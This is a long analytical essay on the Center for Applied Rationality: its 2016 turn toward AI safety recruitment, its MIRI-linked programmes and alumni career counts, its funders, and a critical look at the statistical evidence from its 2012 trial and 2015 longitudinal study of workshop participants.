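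She promised that CFAR would not use its workshops to spread its own opinions about AI. Making AI safe was a research problem, and nobody yet had opinions that others could succeed by copying. CFAR would teach people to reach accurate conclusions of their own, which she called "Brier boosting" after the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

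A reader, Jonah Sinick, pointed out that this score handles small probabilities badly. If an event happens, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 and a forecast of 40 percent scores 0.36, a difference of 0.11. The scores for forecasts of one in a hundred and one in a million differ by only 0.02, although the second forecast was far more wrong. A logarithmic score penalises the second forecast much more heavily. Sinick was only criticising a slogan, but people who work on extinction risk need to tell small probabilities apart.

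Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), posted nine days later, explained how much neutrality CFAR would keep. Staff would give participants all the information they would want, including information that CFAR thought misleading. They would introduce participants to skilled thinkers of any opinion, and would avoid methods that worked less well once people understood them. Salamon also admitted handling the matter badly with two of her co-founders, Galef and Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning more than any intention to mislead. At the end of the year Salamon took over from Galef as president, and Galef moved to a separate project to help decision-makers form more accurate beliefs.

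### The case for staying neutral

Some objectors cared about AI safety as much as Salamon did, but wanted CFAR to stay neutral so that it could attract people whom an explicit focus on AI would put off. One such person, who had enjoyed a workshop that May, replied to *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They felt uncomfortable being associated with AI safety at all.

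A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 camps was more worried about the techniques, arguing that if CFAR's staff worked on AI risk and spent their evenings with people who shared that priority, they would be tempted to develop and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported it. The blogger Ozy made a similar point with an imaginary CFAR devoted to deworming, the treatment of parasitic worms in poor countries. Its staff might notice that people who learned to read scientific studies became less enthusiastic about deworming, and conclude that reading studies made people irrational.

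In the replies to *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*, one reader argued that if CFAR could not pass such an elementary test of rationality, it would fail even without a conflict of interest, so the conflict would add little. This overlooks how rarely people notice that they are failing such a test. Stanovich found that clever people favour their own side about as much as anyone else, so CFAR could not rely on its staff's intelligence to protect it from this bias.

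The lawyer also argued that CFAR had chosen a problem where nobody could see progress. People working on climate change can check the average temperature, and a campaign against nuclear weapons can count warheads. Outsiders can't check in the same way whether the risk from AI has fallen, so they can't tell whether the people trained to reduce it are thinking any better. If CFAR also trained the experts, fewer people would be both able and willing to say that it had failed.

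Defenders of the change thought that people could plan together more easily if they all knew the others were committed to AI safety. One of Ozy's readers added that CFAR had struggled to teach people to form accurate beliefs because most participants rarely needed to sift through poor evidence, and that alignment would give them something to practise on. This is a good reason to teach the skill through hard problems, but the lawyer's objection applies, since people learn slowly from practice when they cannot find out whether they were right.

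Another reader suggested having two organisations, as when Open Philanthropy split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Salamon guessed there was not enough money or staff for a good second one. She said the general workshops would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and partly because it still needed the fees.

The change was less drastic than many of its critics had feared. According to *CFAR: Progress Report & Future Plans* (CFAR, 2019), about 50 percent of CFAR's workshops in 2018 and 2019 aimed specifically at recruiting and training people for technical safety research. The lawyer had been willing to accept roughly that share and had objected only to going further.

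### The programmes

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), which CFAR ran and MIRI paid for, was the first of the special programmes. It began in July 2015 as a three-week course for prospective safety researchers. The 2019 programme lasted just over two weeks and was for mathematicians and programmers "with a serious interest in making technical progress" on alignment, according to CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019). Food and lodging at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California, were free, but participants had to stay on site and could not have a major deadline soon afterwards.

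Participants took an overview of CFAR's usual classes and a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, then spent several days on open research questions with MIRI's staff. CFAR wanted them to improve at four things:

- understanding how their own minds work, so that they could allow for their biases
- noticing where an argument doesn't connect, especially in predictions about AI
- following the main disagreements in the field and judging the proposed solutions
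- doing original research and explaining it to others

A mainline workshop covers roughly the first two. A good doctoral supervisor would teach the others. When an MSFP graduate went on to do good research, nobody could tell how much of it to credit to the rationality classes.

In September 2016 CFAR ran a workshop called CFAR for Machine Learning, which was meant to make machine learning researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI. It came closer than the other programmes to the original idea of improving how AI researchers think, since it could succeed without anybody changing jobs. CFAR found it difficult to assess how well the workshop had worked. Staff could form some idea of CFAR's part when an alumnus reported a new career, but they found this harder when people reported improved skills.

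The third programme, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), was designed to recruit as well as train. CFAR and MIRI ran the first workshop in February 2018, seven more that year and many in 2019. CFAR gave about a third of its staff time to the project. Most participants were programmers, but the organisers also accepted mathematicians, physicists and others with significant technical skill. About half the curriculum was on rationality. The other half was on alignment, including forecasting, various researchers' ideas of where the technical problems lay, and possible lines of research. The workshops were mainly for MIRI's benefit, but they also covered approaches from outside MIRI, such as Paul Christiano's proposal to train AI systems in stages, with each system helping people to supervise the next.

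In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris wrote that the AIRCS workshops he was involved with included a variety of material meant to help participants "think about the world more effectively". The workshops also helped MIRI recruit, because its staff could get to know candidates before hiring them. By December 2019, MIRI had hired six workshop graduates and was considering more. CFAR was excited about AIRCS at that point, though Salamon later criticised it.

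### How Benya Fallenstein and others came to MIRI

*Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, January 2017) traces how some of these careers came about. The best known is Benya Fallenstein's. She was collaborating with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but the idea felt impossible to her for reasons she found hard to put into words. Shortly after attending a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked the question over with a staff member. Techniques such as goal factoring helped her work out why leaving her doctorate felt so bad. She then saw that the drawbacks could be fixed and planned a move that suited her.

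Fallenstein was MIRI's first major research hire after the institute turned to technical work, and she led one of its two research agendas. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, said she played the main part in creating its research culture. He also said that MIRI took him on in 2014 because she had asked after him, and he expected that he would otherwise have gotten involved at least a couple of years later.

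This is good evidence that a CFAR technique changed Fallenstein's career. But she already knew about the problem, was working on it and had an employer waiting. The conversation helped her with a personal decision, and nothing in the account suggests that it improved her mathematics. A patient friend might have asked her the same questions, although apparently nobody had.

Four other researchers at MIRI described what they thought would have happened without CFAR:

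| Researcher | First CFAR programme described | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | Workshop, 2012 | A 30% chance of working at MIRI, instead of 60% |
| Jessica Taylor | Workshop, January 2015 | Joining later, with a 10–50% chance of never joining |
| Scott Garrabrant | MSFP, 2015 | Joining about six months later, or possibly taking a postdoctoral post |
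| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MSFP, 2015 | Waiting several years before contributing to research |

Garrabrant finished his doctorate in five months to start sooner. He was then mainly responsible for MIRI's work on logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Soares considered this MIRI's most important result in five years. But Garrabrant thought he would most likely have arrived anyway, half a year later.

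The case studies also contain some evidence about how CFAR's training affected researchers' thinking. Taylor estimated that CFAR and its alumni network had made her 15 to 20 percent more productive. When she got stuck on a research question, she used Focusing and asked herself things like "Why do I even think this is possible?", which often helped her make progress again. Garrabrant used internal double crux to find a new way of looking at a question he was working on. Soares guessed that 5 to 10 percent of MIRI's research output came from gains in personal effectiveness that staff got from CFAR, and said that double crux, for example, helped researchers work together. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so if they contributed equally, his estimate equals about 0.3 to 0.6 of one fellow's work.

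That would be a worthwhile gain from a few days of classes, and it concerns research quality, which career counts do not measure. Still, it is the guess of one director whose organisation had close ties with CFAR. CFAR also chose whom to write about, and nobody compared the researchers' output before and after they attended.

Some of the largest effects in the case studies came from people meeting each other. Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce existential risks, had attended CFAR workshops or the earlier camps. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, had not thought much about AI safety before she went to a camp in 2011. When she moved to Boston that autumn, she looked up people she had met at the camp and soon became active in the city's rationality community. In 2013 she helped start a group house, where she met two of her future co-founders, Jaan Tallinn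 and Max Tegmark.

In January 2015 the institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, which led Elon Musk to give $10 million for safety research. Krakovna met the leaders of DeepMind there and later joined its safety team. She guessed that without the rationality community, the institute would probably not have been founded in the same form and the conference might not have happened. If she was right, this may well be CFAR's most important contribution to alignment, though it did not depend on anyone thinking better.

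### Counting alumni in 2017

CFAR surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and sent them an updated version in June 2017. Staff read each person's answers and decided whether the person had had an "increase in expected impact". There were three criteria:

1. The person's current path seemed to be high-impact.
2. It seemed substantially better than the person's old path.
3. CFAR seemed to have played a significant role in the change.

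The word "expected" meant that someone could qualify by taking concrete steps towards a job without having achieved anything yet. Donors usually had to have given at least $5,000 to effective charities. The amount also had to be at least $5,000 more than on their old path, and at least $5,000 more than they probably would have given without CFAR. A plan to give 5 percent of one's income could also count.

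By these standards, CFAR found that 159 of its 894 alumni qualified, or about 18 percent. Staff sorted them by their main type of work:

| Type of work | People |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| Steps towards a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Effective altruist work outside technical AI safety and the movement's own organisations | 27 |
| Effective altruist or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
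| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| MIRI | 15 |
| CFAR or its summer camps for students | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Of the 159 people CFAR counted, only 43 clearly belong to alignment. Of these, 15 had worked or collaborated with MIRI and 28 were heading for a technical career, though none of the 28 yet had a job in the field or a record of relevant work. The 19 at other organisations included staff of DeepMind and OpenAI, so some of them also worked on AI. About one in twelve of the 159 had gone to work for CFAR itself or its camps.

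The 18 percent figure could be too low. Roughly half the alumni did not answer the survey, and CFAR could count them only if it learned about them in conversation. About a quarter of those who answered gave too little information to judge, and CFAR counted them as not qualifying. The true share would be close to half if both groups had changed as often as the other alumni, but this is unlikely because alumni whose lives had changed had more reason to respond.

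The figure also looks too high for other reasons. CFAR's own staff decided what was high-impact and how much credit CFAR deserved, and they published the results on the same day as material for that year's fundraising appeal. They also counted only improvements, so an alumnus who gave up valuable work for something worse because of a workshop would have counted as zero, the same as someone whose life had not changed.

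The first criterion creates a problem that the critics of 2016 had more or less predicted. Suppose two participants arrive intending to work on AI risk. One does so, while the other thinks hard about the arguments, finds them weak and becomes a civil engineer. CFAR might count the first but probably not the second, even though the second may have learned more about reasoning. CFAR acknowledged that it was especially likely to underestimate the impact of people whose worldview differed from its own.

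### Why the AI programmes scored higher

Staff also rated the size of each person's increase on a scale from 0.1 to 10. By this measure, the AI-focused programmes scored about 3.3 times as high per participant as mainline workshops. The comparison included MSFP, a workshop on AI safety strategy and the workshop for machine learning researchers, but not AIRCS, which did not exist yet.

The ratio of 3.3 is the average of two estimates. CFAR got 3.7 by giving every programme a person attended full credit for that person's impact, so someone who attended four programmes counted four times. It got 2.9 by crediting only the first programme each person attended. The estimates are fairly close, so the result does not depend much on how CFAR divided the credit among programmes.

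The results depend on who attended. MSFP took mathematicians and programmers who were already seriously interested in alignment, so they were more likely to end up working on it with or without training in techniques such as goal factoring. Among all participants, 32 percent of those CFAR had recorded as already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community had an increase in impact, compared with 14 percent of the others. To separate the programmes' effect from that of selection, CFAR would have had to compare participants with similar applicants who did not attend, perhaps by choosing at random among the applicants it was unsure about.

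The same doubt applies to its other predictors. Of the people whose impact had increased, 35 percent had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7 percent of the other survey respondents. Twenty-nine percent had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7 percent of the others. CFAR pointed out that especially enthusiastic people might be more likely both to do these things and to have a large impact.

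The rating scale's upper limit was another weakness. CFAR believed that people's impact differed by a factor of more than a hundred, and that it was hard to say whether someone at the top should get 10, 80 or 200. If a hundred people are rated 1 and one founder of an important organisation is rated 10, the total is 110. Rating the founder 200 instead would nearly triple the total, to 300. The ratio of 3.3 is therefore only a rough indication.

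### Twenty-two profiles

To learn more about its effect on alumni, CFAR asked 29 of those with the highest impact for 20-minute interviews in July 2017. It looked for people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whom it had plausibly influenced. Two did not reply or did not want a profile, and CFAR left out five more whose paths it did not seem to have affected much. Of the remaining 22, it included 12 for their impact on AI safety, nine of them in technical work, and ten for their impact on effective altruism. It included 12 of the 22 mainly for what it expected them to do in future.

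The interviewers asked what each person would be doing in a world without CFAR. This was a sensible question because people who want to be polite to an interviewer from CFAR will happily say that the workshop changed their lives, but are also inclined to say that they would have done something valuable anyway. The interviewers also asked about other influences so that people would not concentrate on the workshops.

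Among the 22 alumni CFAR considered most important, all 12 who worked in AI safety had heard of the problem before they attended. It was already a major focus for eight of them, some of whom had collaborated with MIRI. CFAR had also recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived. CFAR therefore did not introduce any of the 12 to the subject, but it may have helped people who were already interested to commit themselves or to start sooner, as Fallenstein and Garrabrant did.

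People's explanations fit this. Many had thought more strategically about their options and become willing to do something unusual, such as leaving university early. Some found they could take the possibility of human extinction seriously without feeling overwhelmed, or had learned to sort out conflicting motives. Others had made friends at a workshop or heard about a job there. Some did regularly use a technique for a specific purpose, such as deciding which task to do next or understanding computer programs more deeply. For four of the nine technical researchers, the most influential part of CFAR had been a special programme on AI, although only about a ninth of CFAR's programmes focused on AI.

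CFAR judged that for 13 of the 22, the increase in impact was worth at least as much as a new employee at an effective altruist organisation. CFAR kept the profiles private because they contained personal information, so outsiders could not check this judgement.

### The figures for 2019

Two years later, CFAR started with the researchers instead. It counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some sort of workshop, and CFAR thought that workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in the careers of at least 15.

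More than half of the people in this small field had taken at least one CFAR course, an impressive reach for an organisation of its size. But the courses may not have brought them into the field. Some may have attended after they were hired, since CFAR had run a workshop for MIRI's researchers in November 2017 and another at the Future of Humanity Institute. CFAR itself estimated that it had played a causal role for only about two-fifths of the 38.

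CFAR can also have played a causal role in a researcher's career while accounting for only a small part of it. Taylor estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR. If that range applied to all 15, the workshops would have added between 1.5 and 7.5 researchers, and brought in sooner those who would have come later. In a field of 66, that is about 2 to 13 percent more researchers than there would have been otherwise. Soares thought MIRI was so short of talent between 2013 and 2016 that, if one of its researchers had not joined, nobody else would have filled the place. At least in those years, an extra researcher at MIRI was probably an addition to the field.

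By then, twelve AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR believed that the workshop had played a non-trivial part in nine cases. Graduates had gone to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's alignment team and Ought, a research organisation. Three of the twelve, including two interns, had since left and were not working in alignment. CFAR expected more graduates to take such roles, since earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to have an effect. The report did not include total attendance, so it is unclear what proportion of participants the twelve represent.

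Nine hires in under two years is a reasonable result for a workshop designed to recruit people. But CFAR also hoped that AIRCS was helping participants reason better about alignment, and the hires are weak evidence of that, because a workshop could produce the same number merely by making alignment seem exciting and respectable. The employers presumably judged the candidates' ability, but most of that ability will have come from years of mathematics and programming.

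CFAR guessed that about half of its impact came from things other than career changes, including better reasoning about existential risk, technical education and useful friendships, but said its evidence for these was less clear. It acknowledged that it had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops, and that neither staff nor participants were good at predicting what would have happened without them. It also advised anyone who thought little of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR, because MIRI had received a disproportionate share of the benefit. For 2020, it planned to hire someone to help collect data and to set up an outside board that would publish reports on CFAR's progress.

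Someone independent could test the claims about careers fairly cheaply by asking alignment researchers an open question about what brought them into the field, without mentioning CFAR, and counting how many brought up a workshop. The claim about better thinking would need a different study, in which people judged researchers' work without knowing who had been trained.

### What the funders were paying for

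Open Philanthropy said it made its grants mainly because the workshops brought people into effective altruism. For a funder with that aim, it makes sense to count careers, and the workshops could be worth the money even if they improved nobody's thinking.

It was never an uncritical supporter. When it made its first general grant in 2016, it wrote that it had "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations" and had seen only limited improvement over two years. A passage quoted in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* mentions one possible exception, the MSFP of 2015, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. The praise, too, was for recruitment. The timeline lists six grants:

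| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $304,000 | SPARC, a summer camp for school students |
| July 2016 | $1,035,000 | General support for two years |
| May 2017 | $340,000 | ESPR, a similar camp in Europe |
| January 2018 | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
| January 2018 | $1,000,000 | General support for two years |
| February 2020 | $375,000 | Exit grant |

These grants total about $3.6 million, a third of it for the camps. The exit grant was meant to cover roughly a year of operations. CFAR had published its figures on the 66 researchers two months earlier. Those figures evidently did not persuade Open Philanthropy to renew its general support, though they may have had little to do with the decision.

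Other funders had begun supporting CFAR by then. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, most of whose founders were CFAR alumni at the time, recommended a grant of $111,757 for a workshop for 45 promising AI students. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, gave $150,000 in April 2019 to cover a shortfall. CFAR had not held a fundraiser in 2018, after a controversy over how a council of its alumni had handled allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation against a member of the community. Its next fundraiser, which ended in January 2020, raised $225,552. This exceeded its $200,000 target but was far below both its most optimistic goal of $650,000 and the roughly $760,000 it had raised two years earlier.

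In June 2020, with the pandemic preventing large gatherings, CFAR announced a sabbatical. It remained funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it $260,000 in 2019, had given it more than $1.6 million in total by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

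## What changed in participants after a workshop

People who attended CFAR's workshops were generally glad they had gone. CFAR asked 20 randomly selected alumni about this 3 to 18 months after they attended, and the 18 who replied gave an average answer of 9.6 out of 10. But the founders' plan depended on participants thinking better, and people can enjoy a course without doing so. CFAR's two main studies of lasting changes in participants were a small randomised trial that began in 2012 and a larger study without a control group, which CFAR published in December 2015.

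### The trial of 2012

The organisers of the first mini-camp discussed choosing participants at random, but decided to take the 25 applicants they most wanted. In 2012 they chose some participants at random. According to CFAR's December 2013 fundraising appeal, *Why CFAR?*, 15 applicants got in this way and 17 became the control group. Both groups answered a survey before the camps and another about a year later. Random selection should have made ambitious people and people keen on self-improvement about equally common in both groups, so any difference a year later would have to come from the camps or from luck.

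The trial included two measures that did not depend on people's opinions of themselves. Applicants asked their friends to fill in a survey about them, which could have shown whether the friends noticed a change. CFAR also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored their answers for epistemic rationality, the closest it came to measuring how well people thought. The scores took a lot of work to produce and had low reliability, meaning that they varied too much because of factors other than a person's reasoning. CFAR did not repeat the interviews after the camps and left them out of its later surveys.

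The appeal reported that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen after a year, and called this "non-negligible evidence of absence". It promised details soon, including many more negative results. Two years later, in a footnote to *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR's research associate Dan Keys (2015) wrote that the trial had also found significant increases in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to solve problems.

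With groups this small, luck alone can produce large differences. In a simple comparison of final scores, groups of 15 and 17 people must differ by about 0.7 of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) to pass the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. To pass the 1 percent threshold, as these two results did, they must differ by nearly a whole standard deviation. The required difference is somewhat smaller when people are compared with their own earlier scores. The 2015 study found gains of only 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations on the same two traits, even though CFAR thought its workshops had improved in the meantime, so the trial probably overstated the gains. Keys himself warned that measuring many outcomes in a small sample makes false positives more likely and exaggerates any significant effects.

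One reader of the appeal was disappointed that CFAR had mentioned the negative results and then carried on as if they had no implications. A staff member replied that CFAR had never expected the trial to reveal much, and had asked a few people many questions to find out which ones deserved a proper test. That is a reasonable use of a pilot study. CFAR said it would probably randomise admissions again in 2015 and have results in 2016, but there is no sign that it did.

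CFAR does not seem to have published the full results of its first trial. In 2013 it started a series of online experiments and promised to report each one whether or not the result was exciting. CFAR's *Surprise as a cue to probability experiment 1* explained that when researchers publish only their significant findings, readers cannot tell real effects from flukes. When a member of the trial's control group complained in December 2015 that nobody had published its data, Keys agreed that CFAR should have done so. Staff had thought the study too small to be informative, which he now called a mistake, and he said he was preparing the numbers. Some years later, Nuño Sempere's *On an RCT for ESPR*, an assessment of the evidence for CFAR's European summer camp, described the trial as "either unpublished or unfindable". The friends' ratings, which would have been the most useful part, are also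 missing.

### The design of the 2015 study

For the second study, Keys surveyed people who attended one of nine workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. About a week beforehand, 196 of them completed a questionnaire, and 135 of them completed another an average of 361 days later, a response rate of 69 percent. Their average age was just under 27. CFAR decided against a control group because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

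The questionnaire covered well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity. Keys chose these partly because a survey can measure them fairly easily, and he said that participants' epistemics and their effect on the world were not a focus. CFAR's stated purpose was better thinking, so the questionnaire left out much of what the workshops were meant to improve.

The results use the effect size *d*, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of scores before the workshop. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means the average participant afterward scored higher than about 62 percent of the group had before. In the table, a positive number always means an improvement. The last column shows whether CFAR wrote the questions itself or took or adapted them from earlier research.

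| Outcome | *d* | Significant at 5% | Source of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes | CFAR |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes | CFAR |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes | CFAR |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes | CFAR |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes | CFAR |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes | Earlier research |
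| Motivation while working | 0.24 | Yes | CFAR |
| Efficiency while working | 0.21 | No | CFAR |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes | Earlier research |
| Disjunctive reasoning | 0.19 | No | Earlier research |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | Yes | Earlier research |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes | Earlier research |
| Satisfaction with romantic life | 0.15 | Yes | CFAR |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes | Earlier research |
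| Extraversion | 0.12 | Yes | Earlier research |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 | No | CFAR |
| Social support | 0.11 | No | CFAR |
| Agreeableness | 0.09 | No | Earlier research |
| Growth mindset | 0.07 | No | Earlier research |
| Income | 0.05 | No | CFAR |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No | CFAR |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No | Earlier research |
| Less perfectionism | −0.07 | No | Earlier research |
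| Hours worked | −0.10 | No | CFAR |

The result of 0.12 for extraversion is significant and the result of 0.21 for efficiency is not, because the test compares the average change with how much the changes vary from person to person. Most people's extraversion hardly moves in a year, so a small average shift stands out. Efficiency was measured with a question about the previous working day, so one good or bad day can change the answer a lot.

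### How much participants improved

Thirteen of the 24 outcomes were significant at the 5 percent level, and five passed a threshold of one in a thousand. If the workshop did nothing and nothing else had changed, chance would produce about 1.2 significant results on average. The outcomes overlap, so a single lucky sample could push several of them up together, but luck is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern of more favourable answers a year later.

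CFAR changed the questionnaire during the study, which is a small reason for caution about the results. It removed seven questions, added one, and did not report results for any of the eight. Keys says CFAR removed the first six to shorten the survey. A reader suggested that CFAR publish its plans before collecting data next time, so that outsiders could check such decisions.

Participants said they found a new technique that worked for them about once every 98 days before the workshop and about once every 59 days after it. They tried more techniques, although they did not hear about more, and the share that worked rose from 31 to 39 percent. They felt like doing the task at hand for 63 percent of their working time, up from 56 percent. Romantic satisfaction rose mostly because more participants were in a relationship, 67 percent compared with 58 percent before. Those in relationships were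 no happier with them than before.

Income did not change detectably, even when students were left out, and participants were not working longer hours. A year is a short time to increase one's income, and some participants may have wanted to do something more useful for less money. The result is still evidence against a large, quick financial benefit of the kind Alexander had looked for in 2009.

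The five largest effects all came from questions that CFAR wrote. Its 13 questions had an average effect of 0.20, compared with 0.12 for the other 11. The difference could be a good sign, because CFAR presumably asked about what it taught, some of which a general personality scale would miss. But participants had also spent four days learning which answers CFAR considered good. For example, one question about projects asked how often people tried to foresee obstacles, which is the purpose of Murphyjitsu. That item rose by 0.48, more than any of the other three in its group. Keys advised readers to put less weight on this result and the one about emotions, since the workshop had probably changed which answers seemed desirable.

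### The Anne puzzle and other tests of bias

Nearly everything in the table is self-reported. The exception is disjunctive reasoning, which means working through several possibilities without knowing which is true. Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich had tested it with the following puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

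Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married. The answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Solving the puzzle takes little ability once somebody thinks to try both possibilities, so it suits a course that tries to teach the habit of checking a quick answer.

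Thirty-four percent of participants solved the puzzle before the workshop, and 43 percent solved it a year later. Keys gave it to half the participants each time, about 61 people, because the puzzle would be useless the second time someone saw it. The nine-point rise (*d* = 0.19) was not significant, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a gain of about 26. Groups of this size have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.5 or larger, which here would mean a rise from 34 percent to about 58 percent. Reliably detecting a nine-point difference would take roughly 450 people in each group.

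So it is unclear from this result whether the workshops improved this kind of reasoning. CFAR's participants were much better at the puzzle than most people before they arrived. Of Toplak and Stanovich's participants, 14 percent had answered correctly, as had 46 percent of those who took the 2012 LessWrong survey.

Three other bias tests covered calibration (how well people's confidence matches how often they are right), anchoring (the pull of a number one has just seen) and framing. Keys could not detect any of the three biases in the participants even before the workshop, so the tests could not show whether the workshop reduced them. The participants may have been unusually resistant to these biases, or the samples may have been too small to reveal them.

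### Flattering answers

Keys discussed four ways the favourable answers might be misleading. One is that people may describe themselves as they would like to be. A graduate who paid for a workshop and enjoyed it has a reason to believe it worked.

Keys pointed out that other research supports several of the scales. For instance, people who report being happy on the scale he used tend to have friends who also describe them as happy. Anyone who exaggerates should also do so both before and after the workshop, so the exaggeration would cancel out. He added that people might be especially keen to make a good impression before the workshop, when they were about to meet the staff.

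These replies are most convincing for happiness and the broad personality traits. They are less convincing for self-efficacy, because the scale measures how capable people believe they are. A course that encourages people to work on problems with a five-minute timer could raise that belief without making anyone better at solving problems.

Keys noted that a control group that stayed at home would not fix this, because only attendees would have learned what CFAR hoped to hear. The ideal comparison would be a placebo workshop, equally intense and friendly but without the techniques, which Keys thought infeasible. A LessWrong reader had earlier suggested this kind of comparison, though it would have been awkward to sell. CFAR would offer some places cheaply to buyers who understood that they might get either its best teaching or a weekend of impressive platitudes.

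CFAR asked two friends of each participant to fill in a survey before the workshop and another about a year later. The surveys could have provided a partial check by showing whether people who had never attended noticed, for example, the change in conscientiousness. In December 2015 the data were nearly complete, and Keys expected to start analysing them within a week or two, but the results do not appear to have been published.

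### People who did not reply

Sixty-one people took the first survey but not the second, and they may have benefited least. To estimate how much this could bias the results, Keys combined 12 of the measures into one score for each person. The average improvement among those who replied to the second survey was 0.54.

If those who did not reply had not changed at all, the average for everyone would be 0.54 × 0.69, or about 0.37. Keys thought this was too pessimistic, but he admitted that the true average could be even lower, since some people may have gotten worse over the year and been especially reluctant to say so.

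Keys also looked at the order in which people responded. The first tenth of each group to respond had an average score of 1.29, so the most enthusiastic people did answer soonest. After that, scores fell only slightly between early and late respondents. Keys assumed that those who never replied resembled the late respondents and extended this trend to them, which gave an average of 0.51 for the whole group. As a further check, staff pursued people from the last two workshops who had not replied, raising the response rate there from 77 to 88 percent. The average for those workshops was also 0.54.

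This is the most convincing of his four replies. For the true average change to be zero, the 61 missing people would have had to get worse by about 1.2 on the same scale, more than twice as much as the others improved.

The 0.54 can't be compared directly with the figures in the table, which are all smaller, because it is in a different unit. Each figure in the table is a change divided by the spread of people's scores before the workshop. The 0.54 is the change in the overall score divided by the spread of the changes themselves, which is often smaller. Emotional stability, for example, is 0.13 in the table but would be about 0.24 in the other unit. Averaging 12 measures also cancels out much of the random variation in each, which raises the 0.54 further. The 0.54 is more useful as a guide to how many people improved. If the changes follow a bell curve, about seven in ten respondents had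 a better overall score than before, and the rest had a worse one.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Keys cited research in which happiness, life satisfaction, emotional stability and extraversion do not generally rise during people's twenties, even as they finish degrees, find jobs and mature. Conscientiousness does rise, but by about 0.03 a year, an eighth of the increase he found.

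Those studies describe ordinary young people, whereas CFAR's participants had chosen to spend several days and, by one reader's figure, $4,000 on improving themselves. Some evidence suggests they were different from the start. In a 2013 LessWrong survey, CFAR alumni reported finding a useful technique every 81 days, compared with every 154 days for other readers. This seemed to show a large benefit from the workshops, but the people in the 2015 study were already finding one every 98 days before they attended, so much of the gap may have existed before the workshops. Alumni also reported a stronger growth mindset, the belief that one can change, in the 2013 survey, but in the 2015 study it barely changed after a workshop.

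Keys used his own data to check in two ways whether the participants might simply have been improving steadily with age. If so, older participants should have had better scores at the start. Overall they did not, although conscientiousness, self-efficacy and the quality of working hours were each about 0.03 higher per year of age. He also compared people who took the second survey after six months with those who took it after a year and a half. Steady growth should have led to more improvement in the second group, but that group did not improve more.

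The second check makes slow, steady growth an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out a one-time change soon after the first survey. Someone might decide in January to improve their life, and then sign up for a workshop, leave a bad job and start exercising. They would look better in July and show no further improvement the following year, whether or not the workshop had helped.

### Arriving at a low point

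That possibility is closely related to the last of the four problems, regression to the mean. If people tend to sign up when life is going badly, many of them will feel better later simply because bad periods usually end. Feeling less stuck was one of the largest improvements in the study, and some people may have applied because they felt stuck.

Keys replied that many participants sign up months ahead, so a bad period has time to pass before the first survey. He then asked five colleagues, without saying why, whether people tend to arrive at a low point or a high one, on a scale from −10 to 10. They answered 3, −4, 3, −2 and 2, an average of 0.4, and all stressed that they were guessing. He concluded that regression to the mean had probably made little difference, or had even hidden some of the benefit.

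Five uncertain guesses that disagree about the direction are weak evidence. CFAR could have given participants the same questionnaire when they applied and again just before the workshop. The workshop could not have caused any improvement between those two dates.

A control group would have accounted for both growth and regression. Sempere thought the 2015 study was about as rigorous as a study could be without one, but he was alarmed by slides from an MIT course on evaluating social programmes. They showed that non-randomised methods can give an effect four or five times as large as a randomised trial of the same programme, or a large effect in the opposite direction. Gains as small as 0.17 in life satisfaction could easily be such an error. Sempere suggested randomly assigning people to this year's workshop or next year's and using those waiting as the control group.

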